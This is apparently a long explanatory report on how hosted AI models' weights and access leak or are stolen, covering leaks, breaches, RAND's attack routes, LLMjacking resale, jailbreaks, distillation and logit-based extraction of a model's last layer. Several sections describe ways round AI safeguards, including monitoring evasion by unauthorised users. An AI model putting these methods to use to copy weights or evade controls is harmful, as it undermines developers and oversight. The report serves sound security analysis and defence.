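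The NovelAI leak is the closest known case to what a developer of hosted AI fears. NovelAI had given nobody a copy of its model, yet it lost control of the model within a week of launch. The cost of hardware did little to protect it, because the file was only a few gigabytes and ran on a good gaming computer. Hobbyists also blended the leaked weights with those of other image models.

The NovelAI case is weaker evidence about how well a company like Google protects its models. NovelAI was small and apparently kept copies of the weights close to its code, so someone who broke into either could take both. A large developer can store them separately and pay staff to guard each.

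### Copies in other people's hands

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights, on 24 February 2023. Researchers had to apply for access, and those Meta approved could download the weights for research use only. On 3 March somebody posted a link to them on 4chan. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but by the middle of the month hobbyists had a version running on ordinary laptops.

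Meta could check applicants' identities, but it could not make them keep the file safe. Suppose 1,000 people each hold a copy, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance that at least one person leaks it is 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63%. Even if stricter vetting makes each person less likely to leak the file, every extra recipient still increases the overall risk.

A model from the French AI company Mistral leaked after being shared with far fewer people. Mistral had trained it from Meta's Llama 2 and given it to a few early customers to run themselves. In late January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded it to Hugging Face, a website for sharing model files. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of one of those customers had leaked it.

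Mensch also said that the leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that can help the owner trace a file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three defences that change the weights and found watermarks the most promising, because they are cheap and reasonably robust. A watermark might deter an employee who expects to lose their job over a leak. It would be much less of a deterrent to a foreign intelligence service, and it cannot recover a leaked file.

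*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US policy research organisation RAND, cites the LLaMA and Mistral leaks and counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Hosted access would probably have prevented both leaks, because the researchers and customers would have had no file to pass on. In that respect, the leaks are more like the cracked copies of Cobalt Strike than the thefts from the CIA or Trenchant.

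### Fireworks AI

Fireworks runs open-weight models for more than 10,000 customers, who can also store their own models and training data on its platform. On 6 October 2026, it discovered someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that the intruder used the credentials to read passwords and API keys that customers had stored to test their models. Fireworks said at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models or datasets.

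On 9 November the company said that, for a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also accessed datasets and, in David's words, "incomplete model weights". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying "incomplete models".

Either wording could mean that the intruder got part of a finished model or all of a model still in training. Part of a model is close to useless, but a model saved late in training may work nearly as well as the final one. Because Fireworks specialises in open-weight models, many of the files were probably adapted versions of models that anyone can download. A customer would lose whatever the adaptation had added, but the public would face little new risk.

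Later in October, criminals also reached Fireworks through an outside cloud company that hosted its research and development machines. They attacked the cloud company on 23 October and used that access the next day to get into the machines and run their own programs. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that this exposed more customer data. A person familiar with the breach told Bloomberg that it involved tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

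Fireworks linked the intrusions to a criminal group that sells stolen access to hosted models. Such a group wants login details and API keys, so it may have come across the weights by accident. Fireworks has not explained how the group first obtained the company's credentials.

A customer of Fireworks had to trust the security of both Fireworks and its cloud provider, perhaps without knowing it. Large developers also rely on other firms' cloud services, though they can demand more from their suppliers than a small customer can.

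### Leaks, thefts and what counts as confirmed

Bengio and colleagues wrote that, as of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented. The Fireworks breach came later. LLaMA and Mistral's model had leaked earlier, but probably through people who received them legitimately and then broke the terms. Nobody appears to have broken into Meta or Mistral to get the files.

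The NovelAI breach is harder to reconcile with the statement. An intruder took the files, the company confirmed the breach, and the weights worked. The statement may not cover this case, because Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and NovelAI's product was a specialised image generator adapted from a public model. NovelAI's announcement also mentioned only software and source code, so, on a strict reading, the company never confirmed losing the weights. It is safest to say only that, as of December 2025, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading general-purpose model's weights.

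That still appears to be true a year later. OpenAI has now hosted models for outside users for six and a half years, and Anthropic for more than three and a half, without a known loss of weights. This is a better record than Microsoft or Yandex has with source code, although over a much shorter time.

The public learned of the NovelAI, LLaMA and Mistral leaks because somebody posted the weights where anyone could find them. If somebody published a working copy of a leading developer's hosted weights, it would be hard to miss, so the long absence of such reports is fairly good evidence that nobody has. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen the weights in secret.

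### Near misses

Several people have stolen, or are accused of trying to obtain, secrets other than model weights from AI companies. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account in 2022 and 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the systems that connect them into supercomputers. A US jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

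In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer on suspicion of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. The engineer pleaded not guilty, and TechSpot reported that OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

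The same month, a security startup called Cathedral announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems. It said they had entered through another company's software in less than 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards, eSecurity Planet reported.

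Hugging Face, which stores model files for companies and the public, had a break-in in July 2026. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with public models, but was still checking whether the attack had affected partners' or customers' data.

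None of these incidents should count as a theft of weights. Salary records and internal messages are normally kept on different systems from a model, so an intruder who reaches them may still be unable to reach the model. But early assurances deserve some caution, since Fireworks took about a month to discover that its intruder had reached models.

Stolen information can also weaken a developer's position even if no weights are taken. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the methods and design knowledge used to improve models. Unlike weights, these are scattered across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and an employee can pass some of them on in a short conversation. A rival that learns them still has to train a model, but it can do so sooner or more cheaply.

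### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

For its 2024 report, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. RAND combined their suggestions with published evidence and identified 38 ways an attacker could get a model's weights, in nine categories. It included a method if attackers had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

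The table gives an example from each category and, where there is one, a case from the history of films, software and hacking tools that involved a similar method.

| Category | Routes | Example | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | using a flaw that the victim has not yet fixed | WannaCry |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | using an exposed password or key | Fireworks, 6 October |
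| Undermining the access controls | 4 | a hidden back door in the login system | none |
| Going around the main defences | 3 | finding a less secure copy | the CIA's backups |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | distillation | fans' game servers, loosely |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | a wiretap | none |
| Physical access | 7 | an armed break-in | none |
| Supply chain | 3 | a supplier that has access | Windows code at Mainsoft |
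| Human intelligence | 5 | bribing an employee | Trenchant's exploits |

RAND warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not protect an organisation from the others, so a developer that blocks most of these routes may still lose its weights through one it neglected. Some routes are also cheaper than even security professionals expect. For example, a $180 USB cable gives an attacker full remote control of the device it is plugged into.

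RAND then estimated how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the best-funded states, on a scale from 1 to 5. The score represents the chance that a single operation could use that route successfully against an average technology company with only basic security. Success here means getting closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain, so a high score does not mean that the attacker would probably get the complete weights.

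Eight routes scored 1 for every attacker except states and those with similar capabilities. A company that has faced only criminals has probably never encountered some of these routes, so its experience is weak evidence of whether it could stop them.

The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical break-ins, suppliers and spies, and about what the most capable attackers could do. They mostly agreed that the threat from attacks specific to AI was unknown. They were also all seriously concerned about insiders, who can use attack routes in many of the nine categories.

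RAND gave several reasons why its scores might be too low. Advanced intruders usually remain in a system for years before anyone finds them, and many national security experts said that most of the major state attacks they knew about had never become public. Estimates of an attack's price can also be misleading. An exploit might cost $500,000 to develop, but a state that already owns it can use it again for far less.

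### Five levels of security

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level. A developer at level 3, for example, should be able to stop attackers of the third class and below. The descriptions in the right-hand column are rough upper limits.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | amateurs | one person for several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | professionals looking for easy targets | one person for several weeks, $10,000 |
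| 3 | criminal syndicates and insiders | ten experts for several months, $1 million |
| 4 | routine operations by leading states | 100 experts for a year, $10 million |
| 5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 experts for years, $1 billion |

RAND used the feasibility scores to decide what each level requires. If a class of attacker scored above 1 on some route, it assigned the defences against that route to that class's level or a lower one. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts, partly so that several layers of defence would remain if one failed.

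Level 3, for instance, includes interfaces that resist copying. Employees often need to run or test a model, but most of them do not need to read the whole weight file. They can send instructions to a system that uses the weights and returns only the result. A developer cannot divide the weights among its staff, as the CIA's task force wanted to do with hacking tools, but it can let many people use the weights while hardly anyone can copy them.

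The security levels describe which attackers a developer should be able to stop, but not how often those attackers will try. Reaching a level therefore doesn't tell a developer how long its weights will stay private. RAND pointed out that the chance of an attack eventually succeeding grows with the number of attempts. If a defence stops 95% of operations of a certain class, twenty independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.95^20). A more valuable model will attract more attempts, so a developer may have to improve its security each year just to keep the risk from growing.

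RAND mostly considered a foreign state stealing weights in secret. An organisation would find its weights much harder to protect if its own country's intelligence services used state power against domestic companies.

### Getting a large file out

A leading model's weights may fill terabytes, far more data than a password. RAND thought this size made their theft easier to detect or prevent. A thief who has broken in still has to copy the file, and the time this takes depends on how much data the system lets out.

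Take a model of two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Over a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, copying it takes

16,000,000,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. At one megabit per second the same file takes 1,000 times as long, which is 185 days.

The delay gives the defenders more chances to notice the transfer. If they had a 2% chance of spotting it on any given day, they would almost certainly miss a copy that took four and a half hours. Over 185 days, their chance of catching it before it finished would be about 98%.

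A company that mainly sends out text can set a tight limit on outgoing data. A 500-word answer takes up about three kilobytes, so 100 million answers a day come to 300 gigabytes. At that rate, six days of output would be smaller than the two-terabyte model. Pictures and video take up far more space, so a host that sends them has to allow more data out.

In May 2025 Anthropic said it had introduced early limits of this kind on the systems that hold its weights. It expected to tighten them until an intruder would find it very difficult to finish copying a model unnoticed. Brown and colleagues showed that compression can make the file an intruder has to copy out much smaller, which weakens this defence.

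Developers also have to move complete models themselves, for example when they open a new data centre. A limit that made such a transfer take six months would be useless, so the limit needs exceptions, and someone has to control who can grant them.

Limits on network traffic don't stop an insider from copying files to a portable drive, as Williams did at Trenchant. To prevent this with a model, a developer has to control who can enter the building, which devices they can connect, and whether one person can approve a copy alone.

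Some of those controls belong to other companies. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) explain in *CloakLM* that developers often serve models from rented chips in another company's data centre. The developer runs the software, while the cloud company owns the machines and the cables between them. During training, the weights change constantly and usually stay in a few closely managed places. Once the model goes on sale, the finished weights sit unchanged on many machines for long periods, which gives an attacker more time.

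### What level developers meet

Leading developers generally accept that weights need protection. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the published policies of twelve companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and lists weight security as a common element. Because these policies describe intentions, outsiders still need evidence of what the companies have done.

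Google DeepMind's policy recommends RAND's levels 2 to 4 for models with increasingly dangerous abilities, and reserves level 4 for models that could do AI research with hardly any human involvement. But the Future of Life Institute (2025), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, found that the policy does not specify the measures for each level. Google DeepMind explained that it expected the measures to change substantially. That is reasonable for a document meant to last several years, but it means that outsiders cannot use the policy to check the company's present security.

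Anthropic was somewhat more specific in 2025, when it adopted AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a standard that should leave it "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard did not cover attacks by sophisticated insiders or by states that target the company specifically. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent despite the shared number.

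*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter article, puts the security of leading AI companies at roughly RAND's level 3. If that is right, they should be able to stop criminal gangs and most dishonest employees, but not a determined state. RAND was more tentative in its 2026 report on algorithmic insights, which said that the measures at the lower levels resemble good practices that most leading developers "might already be implementing".

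Both judgments are informal. Better evidence would come from independent teams who try to steal the weights and publish how far they got, or from audits against a common standard. These are still at an early stage. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what the field needed most, and protocols for auditing AI companies' security came seventh. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, a company that sells such audits. RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations for bias.

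Level 5 is further away. A developer at this level could plausibly withstand top-priority operations by states whose expertise is years ahead of anything public. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May 2026. Bengio and colleagues warned that today's data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

Two of the top ten priorities in Gekker and colleagues' survey concern hardware that would protect weights. One is confidential computing, in which the chip keeps other programs, and even the machine's owner, from reading the data it is working on. The other is a tamper-resistant module built to hold a model's weights. Either could help with rented machines, because the developer would no longer have to trust everyone with access to the building, but neither would stop an attack through an employee who has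 permission to copy the file.

Gekker and colleagues concluded that no AI company can handle threats from states on its own. They called on governments to share secret intelligence about attackers, help vet employees and pay for security that a company could not justify commercially. The people they surveyed ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems above every technical measure.

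## Can people use a hosted model without permission?

Even if no state could steal a developer's weights, the developer would still have to send answers to its customers, and it can't always tell who receives them. An outsider who gets an approved customer's access can use the model as that customer would. The weights stay on the server, and the host may notice nothing unusual.

A program that uses a hosted model through an API sends a key, a long string of characters, with every request. The server checks that the key is valid and charges the account it belongs to. It does not check who is sending the request, so anyone who has the key can use the model as if they were the customer.

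A stolen login matters more when a model's release is restricted. Almost anyone can buy access to a model on general sale, and its safeguards apply to thieves and paying customers alike, so a thief mainly gains free use and someone else's name in the logs. Under a restricted release, the login provides much more of the protection. An outsider with a partner's login to Mythos 5 would also get fewer refusals than an ordinary user of Fable 5.

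### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that let selected organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their software. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and around 40 other organisations. In testing, the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used operating systems and browsers. Anthropic wanted to give defenders a head start before attackers could use a similar model.

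The restriction on access to Anthropic's Mythos model apparently failed on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), published on 21 April, reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model regularly since 7 April through a contractor's environment. Bloomberg relied on an unnamed source and documents, and the group supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the group had access to the model before CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.

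Anthropic confirmed less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside vendor's environment and had no evidence of any effect on its own systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin dated 28 April from California's state cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, put the number of people at three, citing public reporting. By then Anthropic had revoked their access and reported no other concerns of this kind. If Bloomberg's dates are right, the group had access to the model for two to three weeks. Anthropic's wording suggests that it learned of the group from journalists rather than from its own monitoring, though it may have known more than it said.

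Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for cybersecurity work. According to The Next Web, the members described themselves as curious. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that they avoided hacking tasks so that Anthropic would not detect them. If so, monitoring deterred the group from the most dangerous uses even after the access controls had failed. But the public has only the group's account. People planning an attack would also be unlikely to show a reporter what they had, as this group chose to do, so the known cases are a minimum.

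David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, was not surprised by the leak. He estimated that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). If 3,000 people had access, each person's chance of letting an outsider in would have to be under about one in 28,000 to keep the chance of at least one doing so below 10%, and few employers could promise that about their staff.

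Lindner also concluded that if a random online forum could get the model, China must already have it. That is a guess, but in June, Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one unnamed person who said that US officials suspected a China-linked group of having used Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was or how it got access. Anthropic said that the White House had not mentioned this suspicion in their discussions of the export controls.

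### The trade in stolen access

Criminals steal a company's API key or cloud login, run AI models on its account, and sell the access to other people. Security companies call this LLMjacking, after "large language model".

Google Threat Intelligence Group and Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, published *The Rise of LLMJacking* on 2 November 2026. It draws on investigations of such thefts at several cloud and AI providers. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that some victims were charged more than $100,000 in a single day. They included financial, retail, technology and transport companies in the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* (Antipov, 2026) cites three more figures from the report: half a million requests in eight hours (about 17 a second, far more than one person could type), a resale price of $60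 for unlimited use, and a bill of nearly $1 million.

In September 2024, *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking*, by the security company Sysdig, estimated that a thief using Claude 3 Opus, then one of the most expensive models, could cost a victim over $100,000 a day. Investigators have since found bills of that size.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how the sellers' services, known as transfer stations, work. A buyer pays the seller and sends requests to the seller's server. The server uses a real customer's key to forward each request to the official provider, switching between keys, and returns the answer. The larger stations can send tens of millions of requests a day. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves connected a stolen key to a transfer station within minutes and ran up nearly $1 million in charges before the victim stopped them.

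Unit 42 attributes the demand to high prices and to providers' restrictions on certain countries. Many of the advertisements are in Chinese, on marketplaces such as Taobao, and Anthropic is one provider that prohibits use from within China. Sysdig had already found people in sanctioned countries using stolen access in 2024. Nobody has published a count of these users, so it is hard to say how many people get around the country bans, but anyone willing to deal with a grey-market seller evidently can. Many buyers are ordinary developers who want a discount. A seller may pass their requests to a worse model than the one they paid for, or search their prompts for valuable data.

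The trade seems to be growing. In September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covered the market for stolen AI accounts. SecurityBrief US reports that demand for Gemini, Claude and coding-tool logins had risen sharply and that average prices had more than doubled during the year. Higher prices could also mean that hosts had made accounts harder to steal. Techzine mentions an earlier campaign in which criminals resold access at 40% to 60% below the official price. A price that low would not stop anyone planning a serious attack.

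A thief who steals access to a hosted model must still send requests through the host, whose classifiers examine them like any others, and the host can cut the thief off. Some criminal products depend on hosted access without their buyers knowing. Security Affairs' *Google* describes Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a private AI for writing malicious software and fraudulent messages, but which ran on commercial and open-source AI tools. Google disabled accounts linked to this kind of abuse.

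Other attackers avoid hosted models because they don't want to be monitored. Techzine reports that a group linked to China ran open-weight models on computers it had broken into, so that no commercial provider could monitor it. This is some of the better evidence that monitoring deters capable attackers. But attackers who switch to open-weight models lose only the capabilities those models lack.

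### Checking who the user is

A host could demand more proof of identity. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5. Anthropic could not check nationality, so it suspended access for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. BitsMinds, a small news site, reported that Anthropic had revised its privacy policy to allow checks of government identity documents from 8 July. The government lifted the order before that date.

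An identity check establishes who opened an account, but not who sends each request. A customer with a genuine passport can lend the login to a friend, sell it or lose it. Business accounts are harder to check, because the host has a contract with a company, and the company decides which employees, contractors and programs may use its key. Outsiders gained access to Project Glasswing even though Anthropic knew which organisations it had admitted.

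Limiting where and how long a key works is more useful against theft. Unit 42 recommends keys that expire quickly and, where possible, work only from the customer's own network. If a one-hour key is stolen halfway through, the thief has 30 minutes to use it. Spending limits also help, because many providers let an account run up unlimited charges and bill for them later. A host could require all these measures for a restricted model with a few hundred customers, but imposing them on every small business that uses an ordinary model would be harder. They also wouldn't stop an employee at an approved computer from passing the model's answers to somebody else.

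Identity checks also don't help when the person misusing the model has permission to use it. Such users sometimes find ways round a model's refusals, called jailbreaks, and the host can respond with new safeguards, as Anthropic did in June. The company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a user who gets slightly past the limit usually reaches nothing dangerous. It distinguishes narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one kind of answer, from universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. As of 30 June Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but earlier that month it had said somebody would probably find one eventually. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale that rates a jailbreak by how much ability it unlocks, for how many tasks, and how easily attackers could find and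 use it.

### What the host can do after a breach

The host's simplest response to unauthorized use is to cancel the key or close the account. This takes effect immediately, whereas the licensing authority for Blu-ray discs had to give manufacturers 90 days' notice and could protect only future discs. It works well against a small group like the one that used Mythos Preview. But a transfer station can switch to the next stolen key, so the host has to keep finding stolen keys, and each cancellation interrupts service for the customer who owns the key.

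A host with good logs can also look up what an intruder did by reading the requests and answers. By contrast, after Joshua Schulte stole the CIA's hacking tools, the agency could not estimate how much was missing to within a factor of 100. Anthropic later required 30 days of data retention for Fable 5. Under that rule, everything the Mythos group had done since 7 April would still have been on file when Bloomberg published its report. Logs are less helpful against resellers, who mix many buyers' requests under one victim's name, so the host can see the requests but not who made them.

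Sometimes the host withdraws permission from one customer while the others keep their access. In early June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, citing Wired, reports that the White House ordered the company's access revoked over alleged ties to China. A press article republished by Rep. Liccardo's office adds that officials had considered export controls but held off when Anthropic removed the company.

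A few days later, on 12 June, the government did impose export controls in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The controls applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees and led to the withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about whether the jailbreak behind the order was serious. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it. Anthropic said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations regain access to Mythos 5, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards, presumably because officials could approve a list of organisations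 more easily than hundreds of millions of individual users.

The withdrawal may not have covered every version of Mythos. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says about 200 organisations kept access to one version throughout. Even so, Anthropic switched off its newest models, which neither the NSA nor Hacking Team could do with the tools they had lost.

When Anthropic withdrew access, it cut off a very large number of customers who had done nothing wrong. A company deciding for itself might wait too long to avoid that harm, while a government might act too early or for poor reasons. Alan Rozenshtein argues in the online journal Lawfare that the United States has enormous power to shut down a leading model but no coherent rules for when to do so, according to a summary in Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The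 Many Open Questions*, describes the government's approach as a de facto licensing system, and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, makes the same argument. A safety plan that relies on withdrawing access therefore also needs to specify who can order it and on what evidence.

None of these measures can take back an answer that someone has already received. At the rate in Google's report, a host that closed a stolen account after one hour would have sent more than 60,000 answers.

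Quick detection still prevents a lot of harm if the attacker needs the model at every step, for example to find a way through a company's network over several days. Closing the account then stops the attack partway through. But if the attacker wanted only one working exploit, closing the account an hour after they get it prevents no more harm than closing it two weeks after.

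## How soon can outsiders match a hosted model?

Other developers can use answers from a hosted model to help train a rival, or they can reach the same level through their own research. In early December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best hosted one by one overall measure. The latest estimate of the gap in cybersecurity, from October, was six to seven months.

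### Training on another model's answers

A language model learns by predicting text one small piece at a time. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. In distillation, a model called the student learns from answers written by another model, called the teacher. A company sends the teacher a large set of questions, throws away the poor answers and trains the student on the rest.

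A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that a Chinese team can pay once to have an American model solve a hard problem, then keep the solution and train a local system on it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries the Reuters investigation, which reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a cheaper OpenAI model translate them. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

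The teacher model can also score several answers that the student model generates to the same question, and training then makes the student more likely to generate answers like those that scored well. Alternatively, the teacher can generate thousands of exercises for training the student.

Distillation works best for particular skills. According to AsiaOne, it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the student's developer still needs advanced chips. In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported training a version of Qwen with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 answers, most of them from its much larger R1 model. The student solved 72.6% of problems from AIME, a US school mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same version of Qwen solved only 47% when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error on practice problems.

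So the student model came close to its teacher on one kind of problem, and did much better than when it was trained without the teacher. But DeepSeek could train it on R1's complete written reasoning. Companies that host models often show customers only the final answer or a summary of the reasoning, which is less useful for training a student.

### Recovering the weights through an API

A distilled student model has its own weights, which may be arranged quite differently from the teacher's. Recovering the teacher's weights from its answers is much harder than distillation, and researchers have solved a small part of that problem.

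Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the complete last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 (*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, 2024). This layer turns the model's internal result into a score for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next.

In ada, the internal result is a list of 1,024 numbers, and the last layer multiplies it by a grid of weights to produce about 50,000 scores. An attacker can collect the scores for several thousand different requests and count how many of these lists are independent, meaning that they can't be produced by combining the others. The count stops rising at 1,024 because every list of scores is computed from only 1,024 numbers, and this reveals the width of the model. The attacker can then recover the grid from the same data, apart from some ambiguity about how its columns are mixed. OpenAI's API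 did not return all 50,000 scores, but customers could make chosen tokens more likely, and by doing this repeatedly the researchers could work out the missing scores.

Carlini and colleagues also found the exact width of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than $2,000 in requests. OpenAI and Google have since changed their APIs to make the attack harder.

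The last layer is a small part of a large model. In the biggest version of GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI published, it holds about 618 million of the 175 billion weights, or 0.35%. The attack works on that layer because it produces the scores directly. The results of earlier layers go through many more calculations before the customer sees any output, so the same method does not recover those layers' weights. Stealing the whole model still requires getting into the host's systems.

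### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distilling Claude. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the companies broke Anthropic's access rules by using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it was after |
|---|---|---|
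| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, uncontroversial replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents that use tools or a computer, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, use of tools |

MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. Each account averaged only about 670 exchanges, no more than a busy customer might send, so the campaigns were hard to detect by looking at individual accounts. They stood out because hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request, all aimed at the same narrow skill. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and followed a common timetable. DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it down step by step, which would supply the kind of training text that hosts try to withhold.

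Anthropic said it was highly confident about who was responsible. It said it had traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched details of Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders cannot check this because the logs are private. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, since it competes with these companies and argued in the same post that their progress was not evidence against US limits on chip exports.

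The US government made a broader accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* quotes the agencies as calling distillation the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies alleged that Moonshot had used 18 US models, including Fable 5, to train its Kimi K2 and K3, and that DeepSeek had used models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

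The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that Z.ai allegedly took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026. US intelligence agencies also disputed the often-cited $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's model, because it left out the cost of data obtained through distillation. They said only that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns.

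None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, and a spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the advisory as an attack on China's AI development. Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports, they defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but they made no concrete commitments.

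Distillation is common in other countries too, and is not in itself illegal. Anthropic calls it a legitimate method that AI companies routinely use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The objection is to using a competitor's model without permission, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict. CyberScoop notes that US AI companies are themselves being sued by authors, artists and publishers, who accuse them of illegally training on copyrighted work. American developers also build products on Chinese open-weight models (Hsiao, 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*), although their developers chose to publish those models.

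Sources disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason those models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, along with engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Z.ai credited the improvements in GLM-5.3, its model of August 2026, to more practice by trial and error in artificial training environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai's explanation is compatible with the advisory, because a hosted model can create those environments or grade the practice.

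The answer determines how much a host could gain by stopping distillation. Better defences might add many months to its lead if the US official is right. If the two insiders are right, competitors would still catch up, but somewhat later than they do now.

### What a host can do about distillation

Anthropic listed four responses in February: classifiers that detect suspicious requests, tighter checks on the kinds of accounts that distillers most often faked, information sharing with other companies, and changes that make Claude's answers less useful for training. It published no figures on how well any of them worked.

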